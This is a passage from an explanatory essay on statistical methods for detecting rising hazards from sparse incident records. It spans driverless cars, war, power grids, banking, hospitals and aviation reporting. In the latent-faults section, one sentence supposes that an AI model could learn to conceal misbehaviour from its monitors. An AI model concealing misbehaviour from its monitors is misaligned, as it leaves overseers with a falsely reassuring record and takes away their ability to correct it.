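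Finally, the method needs measured quantities, but many severity scales only rank events. The International Nuclear Event Scale runs from 0 to 7, and each level is supposed to be about ten times as severe as the one below. In the 2015 draft, costs rise by a factor of only about 2.7 per level, and events at levels 3 and 4 cost about the same. Fukushima would need a score of 10 or 11 to match its cost, but the scale stops at 7. A tail exponent fitted to these scores would reflect the choice of categories as much as the accidents themselves.

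The scale is even less suitable for near misses. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues point out that an event with a 10% chance of becoming a level 7 accident should score about 6, since it carries a tenth of the risk. But the rules cap its score at 3 if luck prevents the accident.

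## Testing for a rising hazard when events are few

A curve fitted to past losses gives one estimate of the danger for the whole period the data cover. To give a warning, an analyst has to detect that the danger has grown within that period, by testing whether the rate of some recorded event has risen. When events are few, even a large rise is hard to distinguish from chance.

### Comparing two periods

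The simplest test uses the number of events and the exposure in each of two periods to calculate a p-value for the change in rate. The analyst treats the total number of events as fixed and looks at how they divide between the periods. If the rate has not changed, each event's chance of falling in a period equals that period's share of the total exposure. For example, if the second period had two thirds of the exposure, each event has a two-thirds chance of falling in it.

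Suppose a plant has 4 incidents one year and 8 the next, with the same amount of activity. If the underlying incident rate has not changed, the chance that 8 or more of the 12 would fall in the second year (the p-value) is 794/4,096, or about 0.19. The second year would need 12 incidents, three times as many as the first, to bring the p-value below the usual 5%.

A rise from 4 events in one year to 8 in the next could be chance, because the first year's count was partly luck and the true average could have been 6 in both years. Under the Poisson model, the chance of seeing 8 or more events when 4 are expected is only 5%, but that figure applies only if the manager knows that the true average is 4. A long, stable history helps because it gives a more precise estimate of the normal rate.

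A p-value of 0.19 doesn't show that the plant is as safe as before. That depends on the test's power, which is the chance that it will detect a real change of a given size. With only 12 events in all, the test would detect a true doubling about 18% of the time. For equal exposures, the total number of events that gives 80% power at the 5% level is roughly

n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

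where *p* is the share of events that should fall in the second period if the rate has risen. For a doubling, *p* is 2/3 and *n* is about 54.

| True change in the rate | Events needed in all | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up by 20% | 746 | 339 | 407 |
| Up by 50% | 152 | 61 | 91 |
| Doubled | 54 | 18 | 36 |
| Tripled | 23 | 6 | 17 |

The 5% level is only a convention, and a manager who fears a catastrophe may prefer more false alarms. Treating 8 out of 12 as a warning will catch a true doubling about 63% of the time, but it will also raise a false alarm in 19% of cases when nothing has changed. This lower threshold makes sense if an alarm leads to a week of inspections and a miss could lead to an explosion.

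### Using the date of each event

Splitting a record into two periods throws away most of the information about timing. The Laplace trend test keeps it. The test takes in the date of every event and the length of the record, and gives a score. If the rate is constant, the dates should scatter evenly and their average should be close to the middle of the record. If the rate is rising, the average will be later. For *n* events in a record of length *T*, the score is

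U = (average date − T/2) / (T / √(12n))

and a score above 1.645 is a significant rise at the 5% level.

In a hypothetical ten-year record, eight incidents occur at 1.5, 3.8, 5.6, 6.9, 7.8, 8.6, 9.2 and 9.7 years. Their average date is 6.64 years and the Laplace score is 1.60, which gives a p-value of about 0.054. Two of the incidents fall in the first five years and six in the last five, so the two-period test gives much weaker evidence, with a p-value of 0.14. The Laplace test detects this trend better because the gaps between incidents shrink steadily. It is poor at detecting a rate that rises and then falls, since the average date may stay near the middle of the record. If activity grew over the decade, the analyst should measure time in flights or miles instead of years.

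Both tests suit a finished record. A manager who repeats them every quarter gets a new chance of a false alarm each time, so the overall chance of a false alarm rises above 5%. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, suits continuous monitoring. Each period the manager adds the new count to a running total, subtracts an allowance, and resets the total to zero if it has gone negative. The chart signals an alarm when the total reaches a set limit.

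For a plant that normally has one incident a quarter and wants to detect a rise to two, a sensible allowance is 1.5. With the limit at 4, a chart might run like this:

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 4 (alarm) |

No single quarter is very unusual, because three or more incidents would occur by chance in about one quarter in 12. The alarm comes from several poor quarters in a row. With these settings, false alarms occur about once in 30 years on average. After a true doubling of the incident rate, the alarm takes a little under two years, during which the plant has about 15 incidents. This is far quicker than collecting 54 events, mainly because the manager supplied the normal rate when setting up the chart. If the true normal rate were 1.5 a quarter,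 false alarms would be much more common.

All three methods share the Poisson model's assumption that incidents are independent, so five failures from one bad batch of parts can look like a trend.

### A record with no catastrophe

Incident data usually contain no catastrophes. If the hazard is λ per year, the chance of *T* years without a catastrophe is e^(−λT). This falls to 5% when λT is about 3, so after *T* clean years the analyst can say with 95% confidence that the hazard is below 3/*T* per year. This is known as the rule of three. After 300 clean years, the hazard is probably below 1 in 100 a year, but the record is also consistent with a hazard of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

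Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayesian methods to work out what a clean record implies about the future. If an observer starts with no idea of the failure rate and then sees a program run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the chance that it survives a further time *t* is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The program therefore has a 50% chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. By the same reasoning, after 300 years without a catastrophe, the chance of one in the next 30 years is 9%.

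Civil airliners were usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) later recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that requirements of this kind had prompted the work. The result implied that an observer who started from ignorance would have to watch a program run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance that it would run for another billion. Running many copies at once would shorten this time, but the evidence would then arrive only after the program was in wide use.

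### How far must a driverless car drive?

Driverless cars pose the same problem. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles of driving it would take to show that driverless cars were as safe as human drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. Even a fleet that never killed anyone would need 275 million miles by the rule of three, which divides 3 by that rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

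The distances are much longer if the cars sometimes kill people. Measuring a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving. Showing with 80% power that the fleet was 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles, or about five centuries for the same hundred cars. If the fleet were only 5% safer, showing it would take 215 billion miles.

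Driverless mileage has grown quickly since then. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the easiest case. Waymo had earlier reported driving over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, the total would have passed 350 million by early December 2026.

At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even zero deaths would therefore barely have been statistically significant, and Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has driven too few miles. Less severe crashes are common enough to test. Waymo's figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers in the same areas. They also imply 183 crashes with any injury, compared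 with about 1,024. Waymo chose the method of comparison, but an independent study also found a lower crash rate. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

The 11 billion miles are needed only to detect a modest improvement. If driverless cars had 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, about the same reduction as Waymo reports for injury crashes, a simple Poisson calculation shortens the distance to 580 million miles. Human drivers would average about 6.3 deaths over that distance, so two or fewer deaths with driverless cars would be statistically significant, and the safer fleet would have about an 87% chance of having so few.

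Detecting a rise in deaths is much harder. At 4 million miles a week, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about 2.3 deaths a year. To detect a doubling of that rate, the two-period test would need about eight years of data from before the change and eight from after it.

### Is the long peace a sign of lower danger?

Scholars who debate whether war has declined disagree about whether a long calm shows a lower hazard. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence has declined over the centuries, and that the "long peace", the decades since 1945 without a war between great powers, is part of that decline. His critics replied that wars vary so much in size that a few quiet decades prove little.

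Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. For large wars since 1500, the gaps between wars were consistent with a constant rate, and a test of the counts in successive periods found no significant change. They conclude that humanity has been "as violent as usual" for 500 years. The test doesn't establish this, because it may have lacked the power to detect a change. Missing data could also hide a decline if historians have lost track of more conflicts from the 1500s than from the 1900s, since the early counts would then be too low.

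The political data are better for recent wars between states. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, restates an analysis that he published in 2018 of 95 such wars from 1823 to 2003. He calls a war large if it was among the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths:

| Period | Large wars | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
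| 1914–1939 (part of the above) | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

The rate of large wars roughly halved after 1939. To see whether chance could explain this, Clauset simulated many alternative histories. He kept the real starting date of each war but drew its size at random from all the sizes on record, so the chance that a war would be large never changed. In 62% of these histories, he found a calm at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1939. He then extended the simulation into the future and found that the post-war pattern would have to last about another 100 years to be statistically significant. Even with no large wars after 2003, it would take only a few decades less.

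The 62% is the chance that such a calm would appear somewhere in the record, while the two-period test is specifically about the years after 1939. If 24 large wars fell at random over 181 years, the chance that five or fewer would be in the last 64 is about 10%. This is stronger evidence of a decline, though still not significant. The test is also fair only if someone had a reason to choose 1939 before looking at the data. Defenders of the long peace can cite the arrival of nuclear weapons in 1945, but starting the count just after the outbreak of the deadliest war in the record also makes a decline more likely to appear.

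The test is also weak. If the rate of large wars had halved, the test would have found a significant fall only about 39% of the time. Clauset says that his result can rule out only a dramatic change since the Second World War.

Other researchers have found a change. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) describes work by Spagat and van Weezel, who found a significant difference in the size of large wars before and after 1945 or 1950 for some definitions of "large", and by Hjort, whose most likely date for a change was 1965. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds some evidence of a decline from 1947. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) tries to date the change more precisely by adding data on how often certain words appear in books, but this method works only if both series changed at the same time. An analyst who searches for the best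 date, or tries several definitions of a large war, is more likely to find a change by chance, and the test should allow for that.

Clauset and Pinker disagree partly about exposure. Clauset counts wars and deaths worldwide, while Pinker adjusts deaths for population. Clauset points out that dividing by population nearly always produces a decline, because the world's population has grown so much. The adjustment is right for estimating a person's chance of dying in a war, but not the chance of another world war, because a larger population does not make one less likely.

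Counting wars cannot settle whether the danger has declined, because the record fits both a moderate decline and no decline. These two possibilities have very different implications. If the danger has not changed, Clauset's model gives a 43% chance per century of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War.

### When the system keeps changing

Waiting for more data works only if the system stays the same. If the underlying rate or mechanism changes over time, which is called non-stationarity, old data describe a different system. In a message that Jones quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), Strigini defends the conclusion of *Driving to Safety* but notes that it assumes no change in the cars or in how people use them.

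Suppose a software product has about one serious incident a month and its maker replaces it every four months, so each version has about four incidents. If the next version is twice as dangerous, it will have about eight, and the p-value for 4 against 8 is 0.19. The maker would need to keep each version in service for 18 months to have a good chance of detecting the doubling, so a product replaced every few months may never build up a usable record.

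Even a repair can make old data less relevant. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix could make a program worse without limit. The only direct way to gain confidence in the fix is to run the new version for a long time and see no failure from it. They also cite evidence that some large systems reach a stage where a fix is as likely to do harm as good.

One way to get more events is to pool data across versions. Waymo combines its driverless miles from all software and hardware releases because splitting them would reduce statistical power. Pooling is a reasonable way to test whether the service as a whole has been safer than human drivers, but a poor way to test whether the latest release is worse than the one before. If a new release had driven 5% of the miles and crashed twice as often as the others, the overall crash rate would be only 5% higher. Waymo relies on separate checks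 before each release to catch such problems.

A compromise is to count old data at a discount. If the old version had *x*₀ incidents in an exposure of *t*₀, and the new one has had *x* in *t*, the estimated rate is

(w·x₀ + x) / (w·t₀ + t)

where the weight *w* runs from 0, which ignores the old version, to 1, which treats the two as identical. Say the old version had 12 incidents in 12 months and the new one has had 4 in two months. With no weight on the old data, the estimate is 2 a month. With full weight it is 1.14, and with a weight of a quarter it is 1.4.

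Discounting older versions steadies the estimate, but it delays the alarm if the new version is worse. It also limits the effective size of the record. If the weight halves with each version back, the weights add up to less than two (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), so with four incidents per version, the whole history counts for fewer than eight incidents. For it to count for 18, each version would have to keep about 78% of the weight of the one after it. That is a strong assumption about how similar the versions are, given that the maker keeps redesigning the product.

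Nobody has a good way to choose the weight. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of how similar two software products are. They also showed that a good track record is weak evidence. If a company's methods have succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer started from ignorance, the chance that they succeed next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in a row, the chance that they fail on the next product is still 1 in 12.

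Another approach is to model how reliability improves as engineers find and fix faults. They record the running time between failures and fit a curve to the growing gaps. Littlewood and Strigini think this often works for modest reliability targets, but they found diminishing returns. In one military-style command and control system, the total running time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, which leaves the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

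Finally, an analyst can use other knowledge to set the prior, the starting estimate in a Bayesian method. The prior for a new version can draw on engineering analysis, simulations and tests as well as on earlier versions. As with near misses, though, scarce data barely change it. Littlewood and Strigini describe a program that needs an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but can be tested for only a thousand. If its makers start out believing in the million hours, a test without failure might raise the figure only to 1,001,000, and anyone who doubted the starting belief will still doubt it. The prior is most useful when several people state theirs beforehand, because others can then see how much of a reassuring result comes from the data.

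### Slow recovery as a warning

A different method needs no data on failures. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed evidence that some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, an effect called critical slowing down. It is usually illustrated with a ball in a bowl. As the bowl becomes shallower, the ball takes longer to roll back after each nudge, and eventually a small nudge sends it over the edge. The paper's examples include lakes that suddenly turn murky, shifts in the climate, and epileptic seizures.

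In a simple model, each reading's distance from normal is a fraction *a* of the previous distance, plus a random shock. If the system recovers quickly, *a* is small. As recovery slows, *a* approaches 1 and each reading resembles the last more closely. The readings also vary more, because their variance is the variance of the shocks divided by (1 − *a*²). When *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance grows about fourfold. An analyst estimates *a* and the variance of the readings in a window that moves along the record, and looks for a rise in both.

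To detect a rise in *a* from 0.5 to 0.7 with 80% power at the 5% level, an analyst needs roughly 200 readings before the change and 200 after it. Collecting these would take roughly 400 years with yearly incident counts, but a sensor that takes a reading every minute can supply them in an afternoon, if the system recovers on that timescale.

False alarms are common because other things can produce the same signs. Larger shocks from outside increase the variance even if the system's stability hasn't changed, and longer-lasting shocks make successive readings more alike. In 2012 the ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated systems that collapsed purely by chance, without approaching a tipping point, and found that the usual warning signs appeared in them more often than they should have. Researchers who look only at records that ended in collapse will therefore tend to overrate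 the method.

The rarer the collapse, the larger the share of false alarms from any of these tests. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of collapse each year, and a test gives warning of 80% of collapses but also raises a false alarm in 5% of ordinary years. Only about one alarm in seven will be real. The method can also miss real dangers, because it works only when a system loses stability gradually. A sudden large shock can make a healthy system collapse, and a stuck valve or a bad software update may do so with no slowing beforehand.

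## When incidents fall while the danger grows

A test for a rising incident rate can warn only of dangers that produce more incidents as they grow, and some produce fewer. In *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, Dekker and Pitzer (2015) reviewed research on industries that brought their injury and incident counts close to zero and then had large accidents they didn't expect. BP, for example, had a low injury rate at Texas City before its accident there. They also cite a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991, in which lower rates of reported incidents were associated with more deaths (a correlation of −0.82).

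Differences in reporting could produce that correlation, if the most dangerous employers also hid the most injuries. Dekker and Pitzer also rely on the comparison of ten American airlines, which found correlations too weak to distinguish from chance. Research on how calm periods can create or hide danger gives a better reason to distrust a record with few incidents.

### Small blackouts and large ones

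When a power line carries more than its limit, protective equipment disconnects it and its load shifts to other lines, which may also overload. In August 2003, such a cascade cut power to 50 million people in north-eastern North America.

*Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) describes a simple model with 1,000 identical parts, in which every failure adds a little load to all the others. When the parts run at 60% of capacity on average, each failure causes an average of about 0.5 more failures, so cascades die out. At 80% of capacity, each failure causes about one more, and large cascades become possible. At 90%, each causes about two more, and a small disturbance has an 80% chance of bringing down all 1,000 parts. The danger rises sharply once the grid's spare capacity falls below a threshold, as in Frosch's toy model of connected failures.

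Another model, OPA, includes the forces that change the slack over the years. In each round, demand for electricity grows slightly and a few lines fail at random. The model reroutes the power, cutting off customers only when necessary. Any line that overloads may also fail, and the rerouting repeats until no more lines fail. If customers lost power, the model slightly raises the limits of the lines involved. Growing demand uses up the slack and upgrades after blackouts restore it, so the average load on the lines settles at about 70%.

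The researchers then prevented overloaded lines from failing whenever fewer than ten were overloaded, as a skilled control room might. Small blackouts became rarer, but large ones became more frequent in the long run. This is probably because the model strengthens a line only after a blackout, so fewer small blackouts meant fewer upgrades while demand kept growing. Dobson and colleagues compare this to putting out every small forest fire, which lets brush build up until a fire escapes control.

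This doesn't happen with every measure against small blackouts. According to *Exploring complex systems aspects of blackout risk and mitigation*, some measures may make blackouts of all sizes rarer while leaving the ratio of large to small ones unchanged.

Evidence from real grids is limited. *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) analysed records from 1984 to 2006. Blackout sizes had a heavy tail, with exponents between about 0.8 and 1.2, which is consistent with the model. But other theories also predict a heavy tail, including one in which engineers place limited protection where it does the most good.

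If blackouts lead to upgrades that change the grid, the record should also show long memory, meaning that past blackouts are related to much later ones. The researchers measured this with the Hurst exponent, which is 0.5 when there is no memory and higher when large blackouts tend to follow other large ones. It was 0.60 to 0.62 in the eastern grid, a mild effect, and 0.46 to 0.53 in the western grid, which is inconclusive. Neither result shows what happens after a utility suppresses its small blackouts, so the evidence for that claim still comes from simulations. Dobson and colleagues say it is an open question how close real grids are to the balance their model reaches.

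### Calm markets and banking crises

In finance, calm may create danger by encouraging people to take more risk. The economist Hyman Minsky described this as "stability is destabilizing". *Learning from History* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2018) tested the idea using 3,700 country-years of data from 60 countries between 1800 and 2010 and a list of 259 banking crises.

They measured each year's volatility, or how much share prices moved, as the standard deviation of 12 monthly returns, and compared it with a trend calculated only from data available at the time. Long periods of unusually low volatility predicted crises, but the level of volatility did not once they allowed for inflation, public debt and other conditions. Each percentage point by which volatility stayed below its trend over five years raised the chance of a crisis by about one percentage point. A typical rich country has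 a banking crisis once in 37 years, so this would raise its chance from about 2.7% a year to 3.7%. The effect was only 0.64 points when they counted just the previous year, which suggests that people need several calm years before they change their behaviour.

Part of the explanation may be the way banks limit their own risk. Suppose a bank allows itself a typical yearly gain or loss of $2 billion on its shares. If share prices typically move by 20% a year, it can hold $10 billion of shares. If the typical move falls to 10%, it can hold $20 billion, and its measured risk is still $2 billion. When the typical move returns to 20%, the typical gain or loss on those shares is $4 billion.

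The researchers found signs of this behaviour in more recent data. After long calm periods, lending rose further above its trend in 37 countries, and so did banks' assets relative to their capital in 31 countries. This makes the result more convincing than a correlation between calm and crisis alone.

The link does not appear before 1914, when stock markets mattered less to most economies, or in a sample of 24 developed countries from 1967 to 2006. The researchers attribute the second result to too few crises, which is plausible because they did find the link between 1985 and 2006 when they used all their countries. Even where the link holds, the extra risk is modest, and most calm periods will not end in a crisis the following year.

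### Faults behind intact barriers

A plant with several barriers can lose one of them without visible effect, because the others still hold. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, argues that barriers therefore tend to decay when people are under pressure to cut costs. A worker who skips a check saves time immediately, and nothing goes wrong. Whether the shortcut is dangerous depends on the state of the other barriers, which another department or company may be responsible for.

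His example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. Different groups had added equipment to the ship, allowed lorries to carry excess loads, taken on too many passengers, set a tight timetable and changed the docking procedure. Each group was trying to run its own part efficiently, and none could easily see how the decisions combined. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) similarly traces several disasters to errors that people made long before the emergency, each of which was necessary for the disaster but not enough to cause it alone.

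A simple calculation shows how hidden faults can make an incident count misleading. Suppose a plant has a disturbance every two years, and one backup valve stands between a disturbance and a disaster. The valve develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average. If workers test it every month, a fault lasts about half a month before they find it, so the valve is out of order about 1/1,200 of the time. The plant then makes its equipment more reliable, which halves the number of disturbances, and saves money by testing the valve only once a year:

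| | Monthly tests | Yearly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbances | One in 2 years | One in 4 years |
| Share of time the valve is out of order | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 100 |
| Disasters | One in 2,400 years | One in 400 years |
| Share of tests that find a fault | 1 in 600 | 1 in 50 |

The incident rate has halved while the hazard has grown sixfold. Counting the faults that workers find would not reveal this growth either, because they still find about one every 50 years. The share of tests that find a fault would reveal it, but one valve has too few tests to estimate that share. The company would need to combine results from many similar valves. A record can look equally reassuring if somebody hides the faults, or if an AI model learns to conceal misbehaviour from its monitors.

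### Accidents made of ordinary events

René Amalberti, a French physician and safety researcher, argued in 2001 that incident reports lose most of their predictive value in the safest systems. The people who run these systems have already dealt with most failures that can cause an accident by themselves. The remaining accidents come from combinations of events so ordinary that nobody would think to report them. Collecting more reports therefore adds little.

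Suppose an airline makes a million flights a year, and an accident requires three conditions to coincide, such as a tired pilot, a late change of runway and a gusty wind. If each condition occurs independently on 1 flight in 100, all three will coincide about once a year. Even an analyst who recorded every ordinary condition would struggle to pick out the dangerous combination, because a hundred such conditions form 161,700 groups of three, and each group would also occur about once a year. Automatic recorders can capture events that people don't bother to report, but they don't reduce the number of combinations.

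Amalberti also thought that safety in such systems stops improving at around one fatal accident in ten million operations. *Patient safety, present and future* (Amalberti, 2016) still includes a scale of fatal risk with the safest end marked "No system beyond this point".

### Aviation's long decline in deaths

Commercial aviation has kept improving. The insurance broker Gallagher (2024) gives figures from a study by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which estimated the worldwide risk of death each time a passenger boards a flight:

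| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell by about 7% a year, with no sign of slowing. It is now about a fifth of what it was when Amalberti described the limit. Risk per boarding differs slightly from accidents per operation, but a fivefold improvement is hard to reconcile with his claim that progress stops. His point about prediction could still be right, because better aircraft and training can prevent accidents that nobody predicted.

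Airlines and regulators studied near misses closely during these decades, and deaths fell. In the United States, however, the rate of accidents and incidents rose between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, as slides from the aviation research centre NEXTOR (1997) also show. Flying became safer over that period, so the count was misleading in the opposite direction from the one at Texas City.

The fall in deaths does not prove that studying near misses made flying safer, since engines, navigation and pilot training also improved. A good record does not rule out a disaster either. In 2025 an airliner collided with an army helicopter over Washington (McDowell News, *Flying high, low risk*).

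### Telling a safe calm from a dangerous one

These cases differ mainly in what people do when nothing has gone wrong. In the OPA model, engineers strengthen a line only after a blackout, so spare capacity runs out during a quiet period. Banks go further and treat the quiet as a reason to take more risk. In aviation, a near miss can lead to a repair, and rules on fuel reserves or the distance between aircraft do not loosen after a good year. Real power companies fall in between. Dobson and colleagues note that engineers at these companies also respond to near misses and simulated blackouts, but less intensely than to real blackouts.

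An analyst who wants to know whether a calm is safe should therefore measure the slack directly. For a grid, that means the load on the lines and how far failures spread. Dobson and colleagues suggest estimating the average number of further failures that each failure causes, since large cascades become likely as this number approaches one. The estimate can use small, routine failures, so nobody has to wait for a large blackout. In an invented grid, the records might look like this:

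| | First year | Tenth year |
|---|---|---|
| Lines that failed on their own | 300 | 150 |
| Lines that failed as a result of another failure | 100 | 150 |
| All line failures | 400 | 300 |
| Further failures per failure | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Total failures have dropped by a quarter, but each failure now causes twice as many others, so the grid has moved closer to the threshold. To detect this, someone would need to record which failures caused which. Dobson and colleagues caution that researchers still have to confirm how well such simple models match real cascades.

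For banks, the equivalent of load is the amount of lending. Danielsson and colleagues tested how well different measures separated years in which a crisis began from other years, on a scale where 50% is no better than a coin toss and 100% is perfect. In a sample of 14 developed countries, low volatility alone scored 80%, and adding credit growth raised the score to 85%. A calm market is therefore more worrying when lending is growing quickly.

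An extra safety margin may not last once people know about it. Rasmussen's examples are radar on ships and anti-lock brakes on cars, which may lead people to take more risk. He recommends showing people the limit of safe operation and letting them practise near it, which may also be cheaper than a large margin that shrinks unnoticed.

Dormant safeguards need tests that cover everything that has to work in an emergency. At Three Mile Island, the emergency pumps started when needed, but closed valves blocked the water. A test that checked only whether the pumps started would have missed the closed valves.

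## How reporting shapes the record

A quiet record can also mean that people have stopped reporting. Before an incident appears in a database, someone has to notice it and then choose to report it, so the expected count is a product of four quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × true incident rate × chance of detection × chance of reporting

The last term is the chance that someone reports an incident they have noticed. In an invented hospital, the four might change like this over five years:

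| | First year | Fifth year |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| True incidents per 100 admissions | 10 | 8 |
| True incidents | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Share that staff notice | 50% | 60% |
| Share of those that staff report | 20% | 50% |
| Recorded incidents | 400 | 1,200 |

Reports have tripled, although the true rate has fallen by a fifth. Dividing by admissions removes only one of the distortions, so the recorded rate still rises from 1 to 2.4 per 100 admissions.

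Under-reporting does less harm if the fraction of incidents reported stays constant. If a hospital always recorded one incident in ten, its count would be too low but would still rise and fall with the true rate. The main drawback would be the lost evidence, because detecting a doubling between two equal periods takes about 54 recorded incidents, which would mean about 540 real ones.

Capture rates do change, though. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) searched hospitals' records for cases of harm that its own reviewers had identified. The hospitals had missed 49% of them, according to TechTarget, compared with 86% in a 2012 review. If the two reviews measured the same thing, the share captured rose from 14% to 51%, which would multiply recorded harm by 3.6 even if patients were no worse off. Staff did not consider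 many of the missed events to be harm, often because the hospital defined harm narrowly. A hospital can therefore change its count as much by redefining harm as by changing its care.

### More reports from better-run hospitals

English hospitals began sending incident reports to a national database in 2003. They sent 66,931 from 2003 to 2005 and about 1.09 million in 2013 alone. Care could not have declined enough to explain that rise.

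*Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data* (Hutchinson, Young and colleagues, 2009) examined 18 months of hospital incident reports. Hospitals that reported more incidents scored better on safety culture in staff surveys and had better risk management ratings. Slips, trips and falls also made up a smaller share of their reports, which suggests that their staff reported other kinds of incident that staff elsewhere left out. Reporting rates had no apparent link with death rates.

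A later study, *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015), found the same pattern, but weaker, when it compared reporting rates in 2011 with a staff survey. Hospitals reported more if staff said that the hospital encouraged reporting (a correlation of 0.26) and less if they said it punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). The reporting rate was almost unrelated to whether staff had seen an incident in the past month (0.09, not significant). Reporting seems to depend more on encouragement than on how many incidents people see, but a correlation of 0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation between hospitals.

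Howell and colleagues also found no link between hospitals' reporting rates and death rates, and they advise against using reporting rates to judge a hospital's safety. In their tables, legal claims had no significant link with total reports, and hospitals with more claims per bed reported more harm. These results don't support the statement in their summary that hospitals with more reports faced fewer claims.

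Death rates are a crude measure of a hospital's safety, since most patients who die in hospital die of the illness that brought them there. These studies show that a high reporting rate doesn't imply that a hospital is dangerous, but they don't show that it is safe. A manager who attributes every rise in reports to a healthy culture and every fall to better care will never see a warning in the data. Separating reports by severity is a partial check. Staff are less likely to overlook a death than a near miss, so if reports of severe harm climb as fast as the rest, greater willingness to report is a less convincing explanation for the rise.

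### Confidential reporting in aviation

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots about the incident, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

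The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in April 1976. The FAA pays for it, but NASA runs it because NASA does not punish pilots. A pilot who reports a possible violation gets limited immunity. The FAA can still take action, but it will not suspend the pilot's certificate. Analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read each report, sometimes call the pilot for details, and then remove anything that identifies the person or the airline. If they find a hazard, they alert whoever can fix it. NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports.

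*Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* argues that confidential reports explain why a person made a mistake, and that they complement compulsory and automatic records. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes skilled pilots who almost lost control in the turbulent air behind a Boeing 757, even though they were following at the prescribed distance. NASA's analysts spotted the pattern, but their finding did not reach the right people at the FAA, which acted only after several accidents.

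The number of reports is much less useful as a measure of danger. Tamuz warns that changes in the number do not reliably indicate changes in safety. Some reports are brief factual summaries that pilots seem to file only for the immunity, so stricter FAA enforcement could lead to more of them even if safety stayed the same. The details can also be wrong. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* explains that NASA does not verify reports, and the FAA notes that even senior pilots often misjudge how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence. The system excludes accidents. Because analysts remove the airline's name, nobody can use the database to identify which airline has a problem.

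In *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*, Walsh writes that NASA expected over 100,000 reports in 2023, 52% more than in 2020, and called this a positive sign. But the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet in 2020, so a good part of the rise was probably due to more flying. NASA said at the time that its work had "approached pre-pandemic levels".

A reporting system can also miss reports from a whole group of people. After the 2025 collision over Washington, NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* found that the US Army had taken only a limited part in safety reporting, although its helicopters regularly flew close to airliners there. NTSB (2026) lists six separate systems for reporting close encounters, and its investigators received conflicting estimates of how many had occurred.

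### Estimating what two databases both missed

If two databases cover the same kind of incident, their overlap can be used to estimate how many incidents are missing from both. The method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches and marks some, releases them, and checks what share of a second catch has marks.

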